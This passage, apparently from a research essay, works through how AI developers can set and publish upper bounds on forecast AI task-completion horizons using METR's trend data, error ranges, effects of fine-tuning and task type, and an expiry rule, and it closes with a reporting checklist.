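| Growth over one year | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Both, if independent | 1.05 | 1.34 |

If the errors are independent, the range is 18 to 93 hours. But they are probably related, because Opus 4.5 is at the end of the trend, so overestimating its horizon would also make the trend too steep. If the errors always moved together, the range would be 14 to 129 hours.

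The trend's starting year matters just as much. METR's doubling time since 2024 is 89 days, which moves the central forecast from 37 hours to about 93 hours, the upper end of the first range. METR gives no interval for this doubling time. As an assumption, the table uses the same error, in doublings a year, as for the trend since 2023. The actual error is probably larger because the 2024 estimate is based on fewer models.

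| Trend used | Errors | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Independent | 80 hours |
| Since 2023 | Moving together | 106 hours |
| Since 2024 | Independent | 202 hours |
| Since 2024 | Moving together | 265 hours |

In January 2026 there was no strong reason to rule out the faster pace, so a cautious developer would have published a bound of at least 200 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is below both central forecasts but inside the range of 18 to 93 hours. Their doubling time of about 110 days is between the two used here. Starting from 320 minutes, a year of growth at that rate would give 54 hours, twice the reported figure. The new tasks may give shorter horizons than the old ones, or the estimate for Opus 4.5 may have been too high. The change of task suite makes it impossible to separate these explanations. Keeping the old suite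 would not have helped, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours on that suite unreliable.

A developer therefore has to restate a bound of 200 hours as something people can measure. With the slope of about 0.6 from the Opus 4.6 fit, a 50% horizon of 200 hours corresponds to a success rate of about 76% on 30-hour tasks, which are near the upper limit of the January suite. The developer could publish the bound as that success rate and test it on a fixed set of 30-hour tasks.

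### Effort, fine-tuning and the kind of task

METR measures the horizons of released models in its own set-up, and someone else may get better performance from the same model. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 122 minutes in one of METR's two testing systems and 164 minutes in the other, while GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in the first and 6.0 minutes in the second. Random variation between runs probably explains only part of these differences.

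Fine-tuning can have a larger effect. On METR's logistic curve, adding g to the log-odds of success on every task multiplies the horizon by e^(g/β). In the previous section's comparison of coding models, the developers' own recipes beat a common recipe by 0.30 to 0.46 in log-odds. With β = 0.6, a gain of that size would multiply the horizon by 1.6 to 2.2. Allowing for one more round of fine-tuning of similar value would therefore raise the 200-hour bound to roughly 400 hours. This assumes that the gain is the same on short and long tasks, which would have to be checked by testing on long tasks.

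The kind of task can matter even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The October results imply a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

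In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate. He finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on generally skilled programmers, while an expert who knows the project can work up to ten times as fast. That could explain a tenfold gap, but not a 33-fold or 41-fold one.

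These comparisons suggest that an upper bound from benchmark tasks is cautious when applied to research inside a company, while a lower bound from the same tasks could be far too high. For very precisely specified software projects, the upper bound can instead be too low. According to Planned Obsolescence, agents already seemed to have horizons of more than 100 hours on some of these projects in February 2026, when METR's estimate was 12 hours. Any statement of a bound therefore needs to include the kind of work it covers.

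### When a bound lapses

A bound should expire on a stated date. Forecasters should recalculate it sooner if a result falls outside the range forecast for its date, or if something happens that the fit did not account for, such as a new training method, a change of task suite or a large increase in spending.

The range for each date prevents a single high estimate from causing an unnecessary revision. When Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the trend since 2023 implied a horizon of 8 hours, with a 95% range of about 4 to 18 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours was above the trend but well inside the range, so this rule would not have required revising the bound.

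### METR's judgement on progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a wider range than its fitted interval. In the fit, which used an index combining many benchmark scores, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

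Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Both would make 1.9 too high, and METR extended the lower end of the interval by 13% and the upper end by 7%. But automating more research tasks could accelerate progress further.

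The choice of models also affected the estimate. Infobae reports that Anthropic had earlier given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released. Both figures are inside the fitted interval. The interval applies to the pace of progress, not to its cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, while Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

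Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the wider range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express reports that METR acknowledged the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. thezvi calls the range of 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but METR gave no probability for it, so nobody can test its coverage. The wider range is still a better guide than the fitted one, because it allows for faults in the index and the baseline that resampling the scores would not reveal. Even a rough probability would have made it more useful.

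### Bounds too wide to guide a decision

A bound is useful only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a 40-hour horizon is plausible at the 5% level. Upper bounds of 80 and 200 hours would both require the safeguards, so spending money to narrow the bound from 200 to 80 would be a waste. If the promise applied at 150 hours instead, the developer would have to act with a bound of 200 but not with a bound of 80.

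Wide bounds can lead to too much caution or too little. If every forecast triggers the safeguards, the developer takes precautions that are usually unnecessary and may come to ignore the bound. But a developer may also treat a wide interval as a lack of evidence and change nothing, even though the interval includes dangerous values. Lee pointed out a related problem with the 5-to-66-hour interval for Opus 4.6, which was too wide to distinguish a real acceleration from noise.

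Before paying for more data, the developer should find out which error matters most. In the one-year forecast based on the trend since 2023, error in the starting horizon accounts for 79% of the squared upward error. Halving the error in the starting horizon would take about four times as many independent long tasks, and would lower the upper end of the two-sided range from 93 hours to 67. Removing all the error in the growth rate would lower it only to 84 hours.

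*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. That implies paying specialists at least $310 an hour. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the same work would cost $160,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks.

Forecasting over a shorter period reduces the effect of the trend's starting year without any new data. Adding more tasks would not settle which starting year to use. The trends since 2023 and since 2024 give central forecasts that differ by a factor of 2.5 one year ahead, but only 1.26 three months ahead. A developer who can introduce safeguards within three months could therefore publish a new bound every quarter, while one who needs a year to prepare has to plan with the wider bound.

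### A reporting checklist

A published bound should include:

- **Quantity:** what the forecast measures, on which tasks and at what success rate.
- **Side and level:** whether the bound is upper or lower, and how often it should fail.
- **Data:** every run or model in the fit, what the analyst left out and why.
- **Method:** the formula, fitting loss, search settings and unrounded constants, and how the analyst calculated the interval.
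- **Tests:** simulated coverage under more than one curve, and the errors on hidden larger or later models.
- **Added errors:** the size of each allowance beyond the fit, and whether it comes from data or judgement.
- **Effort:** the tools, number of attempts and fine-tuning that the bound allows for.
- **Expiry:** the date on which it lapses, the events that would end it sooner and the result that would count as a miss.
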